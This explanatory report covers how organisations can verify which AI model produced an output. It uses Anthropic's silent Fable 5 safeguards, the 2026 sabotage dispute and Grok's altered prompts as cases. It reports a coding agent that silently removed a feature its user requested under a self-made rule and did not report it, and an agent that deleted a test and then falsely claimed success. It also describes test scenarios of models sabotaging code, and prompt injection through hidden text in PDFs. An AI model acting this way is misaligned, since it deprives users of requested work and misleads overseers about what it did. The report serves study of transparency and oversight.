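# How organisations can verify which model produced an AI output, and under what conditions

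## What a receiving organisation sees, and what it does not

Verifying an AI output means finding out whether an AI system made it, which model ran, and what shaped that model's behaviour at the time. An output's provenance is the record of its origin and of what people did to it afterwards. An organisation that receives a report, decision or piece of code from an AI system often gets no such record, or one it cannot check.

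Suppose an insurer pays a contractor to assess damaged cars. A policyholder sends photographs and a repair estimate, the contractor's AI system reads them, and the insurer receives two pages of text advising it to pay for repairs, write the car off or send an inspector. Such arrangements are ordinary. According to the NAIC, which represents US state insurance regulators, insurers increasingly use AI in claims handling, and *Tracking the Evolution of AI Insurance Regulation*, an overview by the law firm Fenwick, lists Tractable among the vendors that sell claims assessment. The NAIC's 2023 Model Bulletin applies existing insurance law to these systems and sets expectations for documentation, testing and the oversight of outside suppliers. Whether the suppliers themselves will be regulated directly is unsettled, and in the meantime the insurer has to answer for text it did not see being produced.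 In March 2026, Mondaq reported, a draft framework would have required certain vendors to register before insurers used their products for claims. By August, PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* described the proposal as covering pricing and underwriting in property and casualty insurance.

### The chain behind the text

Several organisations may have helped produce those two pages. A developer trains the model, a host runs it on servers, and a router passes requests on to hosts. A deployer, here the contractor, builds the model into a service. One company can fill several of these roles, and many deployers call the developer's own servers without a router.

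The insurer is the recipient, meaning an organisation that relies on an AI output, whether it called the model itself or got the text from someone else. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) use "recipient" more narrowly, for anyone who experiences an AI's action without having had any part in producing it. They also warn that the legal terms can mislead. The EU AI Act calls the developer a "provider" and the organisation that uses the system a "deployer", while Reed and colleagues call that organisation the "user".

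A language model consists of a very large set of learned numbers, called weights, and an architecture that fixes how a computer combines them. The computer splits the input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through the model layer by layer. The intermediate numbers it calculates for that particular text are called activations, and they are not kept as part of the model. The computer then calculates a probability for every possible next token. Software samples one token, meaning it draws one at random according to those probabilities, then adds it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature determines how strongly sampling favours the most likely tokens. Because of sampling, the same model can produce two different assessments of the same car even when nobody has changed anything.

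Everything that shaped the output makes up its operating conditions:

| Condition | What it is | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The learned numbers that define the model | The developer, and the host that loads them |
| Adapter | A small set of extra weights that changes the model's behaviour | Developer, host or deployer |
| Numerical precision | The number of bits the host uses for each weight | Host |
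| Steering vector | A direction that the operator adds to the activations to push behaviour one way, leaving the weights alone | Whoever runs the model |
| System prompt | Instructions that come before the user's text, usually out of the user's sight | Developer and deployer |
| Material read | Photographs, estimates, database entries, search results | Deployer, policyholder, and the author of any page the system retrieves |
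| Sampling settings | Temperature and similar controls | Deployer, within the host's limits |
| Safeguards | Filters that block a request or send it to another model | Developer, host or deployer |
| Later edits | Cuts, corrections, summaries and formatting | Deployer and its staff |

Some of these change from one request to the next. OpenRouter gives customers access to many models through one interface, and its *Provider Routing* describes how it chooses a host by default. For each request, it compares hosts on price, speed and reliability, then picks one at random, favouring the better ones. If that host fails, another takes over. Hosts of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, may run them at anything from 4 to 32 bits per weight, and one of the listed precisions is "unknown". Using fewer bits, called quantisation, makes a model smaller and cheaper to run, but OpenRouter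 warns that quantised models may do worse on some prompts. Two assessments that the contractor ordered on the same afternoon could therefore come from different companies' servers, at different precisions, under one model name. The contractor can prevent this by naming the hosts it accepts, fixing the precision and switching off backups. The insurer can't change these settings, so it would have to put its requirements in the contract.

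Safeguards can change which model answers. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, runs classifiers that can decline a request, and a caller can arrange for another Claude model to take over when that happens. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the response data then include the name of the model that answered and, in most cases, the policy area behind the refusal. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so content the user did not type can trigger a block, according to an Anthropic help page. Suppose a thief had hacked the car's electronics and the policyholder attached an engineer's notes on the intrusion. Those notes might trigger the cybersecurity filter, and a different model would then assess the claim. The contractor's software would receive the substitute's name, but the insurer, which has only the finished text,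 would not. Under OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* policy, classifiers similarly send high-risk traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex to the less cyber-capable GPT-5.2. Even the caller may not know that a safeguard has intervened. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with one set of safeguards that the company said "will not be visible to the user" (quoted in Willison, 2026), though it soon told Fortune (2026) that it would make them visible.

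Asking the contractor may not be enough for the insurer. Reed and colleagues give three reasons why a user at the end of the chain may not know of a risk: suppliers keep what they know to themselves, probably for commercial confidentiality; a supplier may not realise it has created a risk; and some risks arise only when components from different suppliers interact. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, add that each party can generally see and control only the components it manages. They argue that open weights are of limited help because the filters, prompts and software around an open model can stay closed.

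### Three questions

The insurer can ask whether AI made the assessment, which model made it, and under what conditions that model ran. A label reading "AI-generated" answers only the first question. The insurer learns more from a model name, but how much more depends on what counts as the model, and usage varies. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) proposes a strict definition in which the model is the trained parameters and their architecture, and the system is one or more models plus an interface and the configuration that connects the parts. Weights and adapters count as part of the model, but system prompts, temperature settings and retrieved documents do not. Activations don't count either, because they are temporary results of a calculation. Filters count only if they contain trained parameters. On this definition, an insurer could have perfect proof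 of which model ran and still know nothing about most of the rows in the table.

In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, complained that its work had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the product around the models. In March the company lowered the default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model works before answering. Later that month a faulty update began discarding the model's earlier reasoning on every turn of any session that had once been idle for more than an hour. In April a new line in the system prompt told the model to keep its final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more detail, and one later evaluation showed a 3% drop as a result. The API, through which other companies' software calls the models, was unaffected. Correctly identifying the model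 would not have revealed any of these changes to a customer.

The episode also suggests that such changes are hard to spot from outside. Anthropic had the code, the logs and its own test suite, yet at first it could not easily distinguish the complaints from normal variation, and neither its internal use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems. An insurer reading finished assessments has far less information.

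### Intended by whom?

Words like "manipulated" and "altered" imply that somebody departed from a standard, and the parties in the chain hold different standards. *Position is Power* (2025) describes a hierarchy in which the developer's system prompt can override the deployer's, and both can override the user's text. Most developers keep their system prompts confidential, according to *Prompt Governance?* (2026), although some publish them. A developer can also change its prompt at short notice.

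In the insurance case, the developer may want the model to refuse anything that resembles hacking advice. The contractor may tell the model to be brief and recommend few inspections, because the contractor has promised fast turnaround. The insurer may want every doubtful claim flagged. If the model recommends paying a doubtful claim without an inspection, it has done what the contractor asked, but the insurer has received something it would not have accepted, even though no one tampered with anything. The insurer has no layer of its own in the hierarchy unless the contract gives it one.

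The default reasoning effort in Claude Code caused a milder conflict of the same kind. Anthropic lowered it to cut long delays, announced the change inside the product, and reversed it after users said they preferred higher intelligence by default and would choose lower effort for simple tasks. A technical check can only compare what ran with what somebody declared, so an insurer that never agreed a configuration with its contractor has nothing to compare the result with. *Trust by design* (Wee, 2026) draws a related distinction between authenticity, which is whether an object is what it is claimed to be, and accountability, which for autonomous systems includes what the system did and under whose authority.

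### How little one output shows

Suppose that 1% of the assessments the insurer receives are manipulated, however it defines that, and that one assessment contains a suspicious-looking phrase, "no inspection required". Suppose also that the phrase appears in 20% of manipulated assessments and 10% of ordinary ones. Out of 10,000 assessments, 100 are manipulated, and 20 of those contain the phrase. Of the 9,900 ordinary ones, 990 contain it. The chance that this assessment is manipulated is therefore 20 out of 1,010, or about 2%.

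The odds of manipulation start at 1 to 99, and a feature of the text multiplies them by how many times as common it is in manipulated assessments as in ordinary ones. A feature twice as common raises the odds to 2 to 99. To reach even odds from a single text, the insurer would need a feature 99 times as common, and a competent manipulator would avoid leaving one.

Pooling outputs helps if the contractor's system is either manipulated throughout or not at all. With the same 1% starting chance, each assessment that contains the phrase doubles the odds of manipulation, and each one without it lowers them by about a ninth. If the system is manipulated and the assessments are independent, the insurer needs roughly a hundred of them on average to reach even odds. Researchers who identify models from their behaviour also accumulate evidence in this way. The method in *READER* (2026) uses ordinary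 exchanges already observed in use, and its verdict strengthens as more arrive.

No number of outputs can show whether software altered a model's probabilities or the model was trained to produce them. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026) gives a short proof. Let P(w) be the probability that a model assigns to the next token w in some context, and Q(w) the probability that someone wants the service to deliver. Software between the model and the user can multiply each P(w) by Q(w)/P(w), which gives exactly Q(w), as long as P gives some probability to every token that Q uses. Another model, trained to produce Q directly, would generate the same texts with the same frequencies without that software. If the contractor's model put 70% on "repair" and 30% on "write-off", either a hidden layer or retraining could make the split even, and the insurer could never tell which had happened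 from the assessments alone.

The argument is conceptual, and Camargo says it is not evidence that any major provider does this. Token probabilities, open weights or auditable code would also narrow the possibilities a good deal. An insurer with a reference copy of the model might well detect that the service had drifted from it. Detecting the drift would not identify its cause, which could be a different version of the model, a new system prompt, different retrieved documents or a changed sampling setting.

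### Kinds of evidence

An output may carry a watermark, a signal that a detector can find. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026), a survey, distinguishes provenance that someone binds into a text when it is created, such as a watermark, from provenance that an investigator infers later by looking for similarities. Bound provenance is stronger evidence, but someone upstream usually has to have prepared for it. Content credentials, which are signed metadata attached to a file, need the same preparation.

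The model's own account is easy to obtain. The insurer could have the contractor ask the model what instructions it had, or read the reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. Reed and colleagues caution that such an explanation has "no necessary connection with the truth". Statistical tests avoid that weakness by comparing many outputs with those of a known model. They can work without the provider's help, but they have the limits that Camargo describes.

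Stronger guarantees require the provider to take part. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a host ran a computation correctly with a particular set of weights, without revealing the weights. In hardware attestation, a chip signs a report on the software it is running. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) describes a design in which the provider runs the model inside a protected area of the chip and commits in advance to the weights and serving configuration. Any later change to the configuration produces a different report. An auditor could check a signed answer against the original report without seeing the weights.

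Disclosure by the provider or deployer ranges from a sentence in a contract to a signed record. Camargo proposes a deployment manifest that lists a short value computed from each layer of the system, including the weights, the system prompt and the sampler. If a layer changed, its value would change too, so authorised auditors could establish whether the system had changed since its evaluation without the provider having to publish the contents. *AEX* (2026) proposes signed records that link a request to its output through any intermediaries, including any changes they make, and presents this as a narrower claim than proof of exactly which model was used.

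For each kind of evidence, a recipient needs to know what it shows, whom they have to trust, what it requires and what stays hidden. The signed output record in *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) is a simple example. The deployer signs the record, and anyone who trusts the deployer's key can confirm who issued the text and that it has not changed since. The calculation takes little computing power, but the insurer has to keep a list of trusted keys, and the contractor has to sign every assessment. The signature does not establish whether the content is safe or follows policy. If the policyholder had doctored the repair estimate before the model read it, the signature on the assessment would still be valid.

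## Claude Fable 5's undisclosed safeguards and the sabotage dispute of 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small number of vetted partners, and Claude Fable 5, which has the same weights but more safeguards, went to everyone else. Anthropic published a 319-page *System Card* (2026) with them, covering the model's tests and risks. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* located one safeguard on page 13 that differed from all the rest. If a request concerned developing frontier (the most advanced) language models, Fable 5 would still answer, but less well than it could, and Anthropic would not tell the user.

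Anthropic rewrote the passage two days later, but the original wording survives in quotations, including a long one by Willison. Anthropic wrote that the safeguards would rely on "methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning". The safeguards targeted work on pretraining pipelines (the systems that run a model's first and largest round of training), infrastructure for training across many machines, and AI chip design.

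The company estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Those organisations could therefore have had a much larger share of their own requests affected. If nearly all the affected requests came from them and they sent as much traffic as the average customer, that share would have been at least three in ten. It would have been lower if they were heavier users.

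Fable 5 handled other sensitive subjects openly. A request that triggered the classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs) went to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, and the user saw a notice. According to *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, an essay written the day after the release, Anthropic's launch post listed only these categories and promised that users would be told of every fallback. The policy on frontier development appeared only in the system card, where critics learned of it, and Anthropic did not intend to disclose when it was applied.

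### How the three methods work

In all three methods, software first examines the incoming request. If the request looks like frontier development, the host changes something before or while the model computes its answer. Anthropic named the methods without describing its own versions, but engineers use all three widely.

In prompt modification, the host rewrites the user's request or adds text to it. Suppose an engineer asks for the fastest way to split a training run across a thousand chips. The host's software could add a line telling the model to keep to textbook advice. The model processes the question and the added line as a single sequence of tokens, so both affect its output probabilities. The engineer sees only the original question and a competent but rather general answer.

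A steering vector acts further inside. At each layer the activations form a long list of numbers, which engineers can treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Some directions in that space correspond to features of the text, such as its tone or whether it refuses a request. One common way to find a direction is to run the model on two contrasting sets of texts, say thorough solutions and superficial ones, average the activations for each set, and subtract one average from the other. While the model is answering, the host adds the direction to the activations at a chosen layer:

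h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original activation, v is the direction, α is the strength, and h′ is what the next layer receives. The host can repeat the addition for every token.

An invented example with two numbers instead of thousands shows the effect. Let the final activation be h = (2, 1), where the first number is the model's score for recommending an advanced method and the second is its score for a basic one. To turn the scores into probabilities, the computer raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, which gives the advanced method 73%. If the host adds v = (−1, 1) with α = 0.5, the activation becomes (1.5, 1.5) and each method has a 50% probability. With α = 1, the activation becomes (1, 2) and the advanced method drops to 27%, so the model can still recommend the better method but does so less often.

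Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples, which ordinarily changes all its weights. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning usually freezes the original weights and trains a small adapter. In a widely used form called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, the adapter consists of two thin matrices, B and A, whose product corrects one of the model's large weight matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, together they contain 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. A developer could train such an adapter on examples of mediocre answers to requests about frontier development, store it on the server with the model, and switch it on only for flagged requests.

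None of these methods can be detected from the text of an answer, because each only shifts the token probabilities, and the unaltered model could have produced the same mediocre answer by chance. The response data would not have revealed them either, since it would still have named the model as "Fable 5". A cryptographic proof might expose some of them, depending on what the provider has committed to.

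An intervention that is too strong may have visible effects. Anthropic reported that early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures in the model and signs of distress, which the company tracked as a possible welfare problem. The launched version did not raise the company's measures of distress.

Anthropic later described the safeguard as "runtime modification", a change made while the model is serving requests. A developer can also limit a model during training, so that the weights themselves lack an ability. That limit applies to every user until the developer replaces the model, so one customer's test results should hold for another. A serving-time change can apply to a single account or request and be removed the next day, so if one customer's test finds no limit, that is very weak evidence for another customer. Adapters share features of both methods, since the developer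 trains them in advance but decides at serving time when to use them.

### Why Anthropic hid the safeguard, and why it relented

Anthropic gave separate reasons for restricting this work and for concealing the restriction. It said it restricted the work because it worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards, though it said it was still uncertain how severe the risk was. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but such terms only restrain customers who follow them.

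According to a company statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Anthropic concealed the safeguards because users can probe visible ones, which therefore have to be robust and take longer to develop. The statement said that invisible safeguards could be narrower, so Anthropic could release the model quickly with very few false positives. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* expands on the argument about probing. Automated attacks send many variants of a request and use each result to choose the next, and a slightly worse answer is much less informative to them than a notice that the request has been flagged. The argument is reasonable, but the essay also points out that it leaves unclear why Anthropic did not conceal its safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, where misuse seems more dangerous.

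Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the backlash began within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "appalling" and anti-science. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said it greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while weakening it for others, which would widen the imbalance of power. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, worried about the policy's effect on AI research into cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

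Some of these objections are to the restriction itself and would apply even if Anthropic had announced it, while others are to its secrecy. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the system card, accepts that Anthropic had legitimate reasons, possibly including competitive ones, to keep its model out of rivals' development work, but calls hiding the restriction a serious mistake. The secrecy is the greater problem for a recipient, because an organisation that knows a model is restricted can use another one.

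Secrecy also makes errors hard to correct. When users see a mistaken refusal, they complain, and their complaints help the developer improve its classifiers. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* argues that a silent safeguard removes this feedback and could grow in scope without anyone outside the company noticing. Safety researchers consulted for the essay could not tell whether their own projects would trigger the safeguard, and were reluctant to use Fable 5 at all. The contractor in the insurance example would have faced similar uncertainty if it had asked Fable 5 to help train a model that recognises dented doors. Anthropic was not targeting such work, but a false positive would have looked to the contractor like ordinary mediocre advice.

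On 10 June Anthropic reversed its position. It told Fortune, "We made the wrong tradeoff", and warned that visible safeguards might produce more false positives. Under the revised system card, a flagged request in Anthropic's own apps goes to the latest Opus model, then Opus 4.8, with a notice to the user. In the API, a flagged request now gets the same refusal and optional fallback as one flagged by the cybersecurity filter.

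A commenter on the essay soon encountered one of these fallbacks while using Fable 5 to check doubtful mathematics in a machine-learning preprint. The substitute model's work was so good that the commenter would not have detected the switch without the notice. This is a single anecdote, but if a user doing technical work can miss the replacement of an entire model, users would probably miss a subtler adjustment too.

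The visible version also lets outsiders interpret test results. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests coding through a command line, Anthropic reported 88% for Mythos 5 and 84.3% for Fable 5. It added that in 20.9% of Fable 5's trials, a safety refusal occurred and Opus 4.8 finished the task. Customers can therefore see a likely cause of the lower score. If the safeguard had been silent, an outside tester would have attributed the difference to the model.

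### The complaints of November

In November 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which again share an underlying model. This time it announced a limit in the launch post. *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (Breunig, 2026) quotes the post, which said that during training the company had held back the research abilities "that could most directly accelerate AI development". The new models performed at about the level of the older Claude Opus 5.5 in areas including optimising kernels (the small programs that do the heavy calculation on AI chips) and improving language-model architectures.

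On 24 November Pietro Schirano, whose LinkedIn profile lists past contract work for Anthropic, wrote on X that Claude models would "try to sabotage the work at every stage" if people used them for machine-learning research. Schirano had built an add-on called DoNotSabotage to send such work to rival models. *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) reports that Anthropic spokesperson Edwin Wee Arbus replied the next day, "we don't degrade answers about AI research at serving time". Arbus added that Anthropic had limited some of Fable 5.2's research skills, "like kernel work", in training.

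A developer called Astropulse, initially sceptical, then offered apparent confirmation. KIberblick's *Claude als Saboteur?* (2026) describes how Astropulse compared a model whose training Claude had supervised for 24,000 steps with one that Google's Gemini Neon had trained for only 4,000. Astropulse also had Gemini audit other projects and reported that it found "active decisions" by Claude to slow down the developer's tools. The comparison may show that Claude did worse, but it cannot show why, because two AI systems given the same project will make many different choices about code and settings, and Anthropic had already said that Fable 5.2 was weaker at some of this work.

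Jake Kozloski, founder of the dating company Keeper, made the most detailed complaint, which had little to do with AI research. He was using Claude to build racial and IQ filters into Keeper's product. He wrote that Claude had "silently added rules to ignore users' explicit skin-tone preferences" and had deliberately spoiled a model for estimating IQ. Some readers were more troubled by the product than by the complaint. Kozloski also published a timestamped account of the agent's work. As Pearl reads it, the agent appeared to agree to add the race policy, later removed it under a rule it had made for itself, and did not report the removal.

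Arbus gave a longer answer on 27 November, writing that Claude "has not been trained to sabotage work" and that its mistakes were not sabotage. Arbus said some of the reports looked like what Anthropic calls overcaution, in which Claude "gets overly attached to rules it makes for itself during long-running tasks". According to Arbus, users could ask Claude to review and delete those rules, and Anthropic was working to reduce the behaviour in later models. Arbus also noted that some circulating screenshots came from the outdated Fable 5 system card. KIberblick observed that Anthropic had issued no formal statement by 28 November, although Arbus wrote as "we".

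Several complaints relied on Claude's own account of its behaviour. Schirano reported that Claude would admit to "a mistake" without explaining it. Breunig argues that a model's apology is not evidence of anything, which fits how these systems work. A model accused of sabotage generates a likely continuation of the conversation, and an apology is very likely. If a host had used a steering vector or an adapter, the conversation would contain no record of it. Whether a model can detect such changes in its own activations is a separate experimental question. A denial from Claude would be equally weak evidence. Gemini's audit is similarly limited, because it could correctly identify slow code without establishing why Claude wrote it.

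The Keeper log is better evidence than any of these statements. If the log is complete and accurate, the agent removed something its user had asked for and did not mention the removal in its report, whatever it later said about its motives.

### Four explanations

| Explanation | What would have happened | Pattern to look for | Most useful record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention while serving | Anthropic's software weakened the answers to flagged requests | Quality falls for certain topics or accounts, although the same weights do better elsewhere | Anthropic's serving logs, with classifier results and any change to prompts, activations or adapters |
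| Change in training | The weights lacked certain abilities | All users meet the same weakness in the same subjects | Training records, and tests against Opus 5.5 |
| The model's own rule | The agent adopted a rule during a long task and followed it against the user's wishes | Trouble starts when the rule appears and ends when someone deletes it | The full session log, including the agent's notes |
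| Ordinary error | The model failed at a difficult task or misreported its work | Failures are as common on unrelated tasks of equal difficulty | Repeated runs on matched tasks |

Ordinary error must account for some of the complaints, because coding agents misreport their work fairly often. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions and found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2%. In one, an agent deleted a test it could not convert, then reported that it had converted the set. At that rate, if sessions are independent, a team that runs 50 of them has a 64% chance of seeing at least one severe case. Research tasks may go wrong more often. According to Kowalski (2026), in *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work*, Anthropic's own system card shows that Mythos 5.2 quit without running an experiment in 63% of research tests. That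 figure does not identify a cause, but if failures are so common, nobody can tell from the number of complaints which explanation is right.

*Does Task Framing Change How Claude Code Works?* (2026), a preliminary controlled study prompted by the November posts, gave Claude Code the same tasks and changed only what the instructions said about how the code would be used. One group of runs received the plain task. A second was told that the code would become training data for a new model, and a third was also told that no human would review it. On a kernel-writing test, the cost of a session rose by 42% to 62%. Quality at first fell by 25%, but in a larger rerun the gap shrank and was statistically inconclusive. On a second task, fixing a planted bug in the training code of a small language model, Claude Code took more turns (5.7 on average instead of 4.8) but found the same fix every time.

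These results give little support to the idea that Claude does worse work when told that the work will help train a model, but they leave other possibilities open. The repair task was easy enough that every run succeeded, so it could hardly have revealed a loss of quality. A safeguard triggered by the subject of a request would have affected all the kernel runs alike, including the plain ones, so comparing them would not have revealed it. To detect such a safeguard, a tester would need to present the same kernel in two settings, such as part of a language model and part of a weather simulation.

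Even a clear gap between those two settings would not show whether a limit was added at serving time or trained into the model, because a developer can train a model to do worse when it recognises AI research. Comparing Fable 5.2 with Mythos 5.2 would help if only Fable 5.2 carried the suspected safeguard, though few customers have access to both. The two share an underlying model, so a limit built into that model should affect both equally, and a gap on research tasks would point to something added at serving time.

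Anthropic has confirmed only one explanation, the limit in training, which could account for disappointing kernels and architectures. It does not explain Keeper's case, because Keeper's filters have little to do with the named subjects. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Denies Claims That Claude is Trained To Sabotage Work* (2026), the complaints covered a range of uses, so a single limit on AI research is unlikely to explain them all.

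Keeper's log fits the third explanation best, and other research makes that explanation plausible. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues) describes test scenarios in which frontier models sabotaged code or mislabelled data. Because the scenarios were constructed, they do not show how often this happens in ordinary use, but they do show that a model can work against its user without a hidden instruction from its developer. Kozloski and Arbus may be describing the same event. Anthropic can be right that it never trained Claude to sabotage anyone, even if Keeper received work that departed from its instructions and was not told. Keeper could test the explanation as Arbus suggested, by deleting the agent's rules and running the task again.

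There is no public evidence that Anthropic was secretly weakening answers while serving them in November. People suspect it because the company had announced exactly that in June. Its handling of earlier complaints added to the suspicion. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* that when Claude Code got worse in the spring, Anthropic at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. However, Anthropic itself published both the June safeguard and the November training limit, and Arbus's denial about serving-time changes was specific enough that the company's own logs could disprove it if it were false.

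Customers do not have those logs. Since June, the API has returned a reason when a safeguard blocks a request. Anthropic could also attach a signed statement to every response that lists any changes its software made to the prompt, activations or adapters, or confirms there were none. Customers would still have to trust Anthropic to fill it in honestly, but they would have a specific claim about their own request that an auditor with access to the serving logs could check.

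## Hidden instructions: Grok's altered prompt and papers addressed to AI reviewers

In two incidents in 2025, people changed an AI system's answers by adding words to its input. In May an employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, altered the system prompt of its chatbot, Grok. In July reporters found that researchers had hidden text in their manuscripts to ask AI reviewers for praise. In both cases the people who relied on the output could not see the added words.

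### Grok in May 2025

Grok replies to posts on Musk's social network X when a user tags it. Its prompt had already caused a dispute in February 2025, when users noticed a line telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation (Fortune, 2025). They could read the line because xAI left the prompt open to users. xAI removed the line, and its co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed a former OpenAI employee who, he said, had not yet absorbed xAI's culture.

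The May change came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on Wednesday the 14th. Grok's replies about baseball and video games began to include comments about "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim with little evidence. Aric Toler, a New York Times reporter, first documented the behaviour, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). The computer scientist Jen Golbeck posted a photograph from a dog show, asked "is this true?", and got a reply about attacks on white farmers. In an article carried by Newsday (2025), Golbeck said that somebody had clearly hard-coded the answer, because chatbot replies normally vary and these kept making nearly identical points.

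A single reply was strong evidence here, unlike the suspicious phrase in the insurance example, because an unaltered model would almost never respond to a dog photograph by discussing South African politics. However, Golbeck thought that whoever changed the prompt had made a mistake that caused the answer to appear far more often than intended. If the instruction had applied only to questions about South Africa, the replies would have looked like Grok's usual answers, and only someone who had kept earlier answers to the same questions could have spotted the difference.

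Outsiders could tell that somebody had intervened, but not how. Some asked Grok, which gave incompatible answers. Futurism's *Smoking Gun?* describes how the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci got it to output what it called its verbatim prompt, including an order to present the claim as real even in reply to unrelated questions. Grok's replies to other users attributed the behaviour to an "overzealous instruction" from its creators. A later reply to Mediaite, reported in *Elon Musk's Grok AI Can't Stop Talking About 'White Genocide'* (2025), attributed it to a fine-tuning update that had given the topic too much weight. Tufekci's version is the most plausible, since a system prompt is part of a model's input and the model can copy it out. But Grok was also citing users' posts and press reports as evidence of tampering, so its answers may have repeated their guesses.

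xAI explained itself nearly two days after the change. Its statement, which VentureBeat printed in full, said that an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and that whoever made it had circumvented the company's code review. The statement did not name the person or quote the altered text. xAI promised further checks on prompt changes and a monitoring team on duty around the clock. It also began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could review every change.

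### Testing the remedy

A published prompt is useful to a recipient only if it matches the one in use. Eight weeks later it did not.

*Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reported that xAI updated Grok's public prompt over the weekend of 4 July to tell it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Late on 7 July, a separate update to software that prepares the bot's input began adding outdated instructions. Grok then praised Hitler and repeated antisemitic tropes. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the second update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot.

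To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, removing parts of the instructions and checking whether the behaviour stopped. It blamed three lines, reproduced by Willison (2025). One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and the others were instructions to reflect the tone of a post and reply as a human would. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out that the line about offending people was not in the history of the published prompts.

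Anyone who checked the repository during the incident would have found a suspicious line about political incorrectness, which was not the line xAI later blamed. Both lines may have contributed, and outsiders cannot repeat xAI's experiments to find out.

Staff updated the repository by hand, and Willison recommended publishing each new prompt automatically when it goes into use. That would help, but it might not have revealed the July error, because even an accurate copy of the prompt file would leave out any lines that other code adds later. To show those lines, xAI would have to publish the instructions as the model receives them. Even then, the public copy would leave out changes made for individual requests, such as the prompt modification Anthropic planned for Claude Fable 5.

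The repository did record some changes. In mid-July, after Grok had given its surname as Hitler, xAI publicly added an instruction telling Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity (Willison, 2025).

Asking Grok for its prompt is a poor way to check whether the published copy is accurate. In July 2025 an anonymous user reported that Grok 4 Heavy, the most expensive version, refused to reveal its prompt. Willison first thought this was deliberate, then added that a display fault might explain it. Another user extracted a prompt, but Willison noted that Grok might have found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt through a web search. Publishing the prompt makes this test less reliable, because a model with web access can find the official text and repeat it even if a different prompt is in use.

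A system prompt also doesn't show the other conditions that affect a model's output. After xAI withdrew the February instruction, Grok's answers about Musk and Trump remained softer than before. The Decoder reports that tests in April still found the difference, although xAI said that the prompt had not changed. The publication suggests that xAI may have adjusted output probabilities or fine-tuned the model. Grok also reads current posts on X, so different search results could have had the same effect. When someone called for openness about controls beyond the prompt, Babuschkin replied, "Good point". In July, Musk wrote in a post quoted by Maginative (2025) that several hours of work on the system prompt had not solved Grok's problems because too much "garbage" came in at the level of the underlying model.

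xAI still disclosed more than some competitors. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found in November that Google DeepMind and Meta published no system prompts for their frontier systems. xAI's repository covered several Grok products and also the text that xAI places before the input of customers who reach Grok through its API. A business that writes its own system prompt for Grok may not realise that another one precedes it.

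The repository was still public in late May 2026, but SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page that tracks it, listed its last change as six months earlier. By then *System Prompts Leaks*, an unofficial collection, included a prompt for a newer model, Grok 4.2. If xAI changed any prompts during those six months, it did not publish the changes in the repository, as it had promised to do.

### Text that only the model reads

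A model receives its instructions and the material it is meant to work on as a single sequence of tokens, with nothing that reliably separates the two. In prompt injection, someone plants instructions in the material so that the model follows them instead of its user. Security researchers call the attack indirect when the instructions arrive in a document or web page that the user supplies in good faith. In *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, Lin (2025) traces wide awareness of the attack to March 2023, when the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan used hidden text on a personal web page to make Microsoft's Bing chatbot give false information. Job applicants soon tried the same trick on software that screens CVs.

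PDF files suit hidden instructions because they store each character with its colour, size and position. A person reading the page cannot see white text on a white background, but software that prepares the file for a language model often extracts the characters and discards their appearance, so the model receives the hidden sentence as ordinary text.

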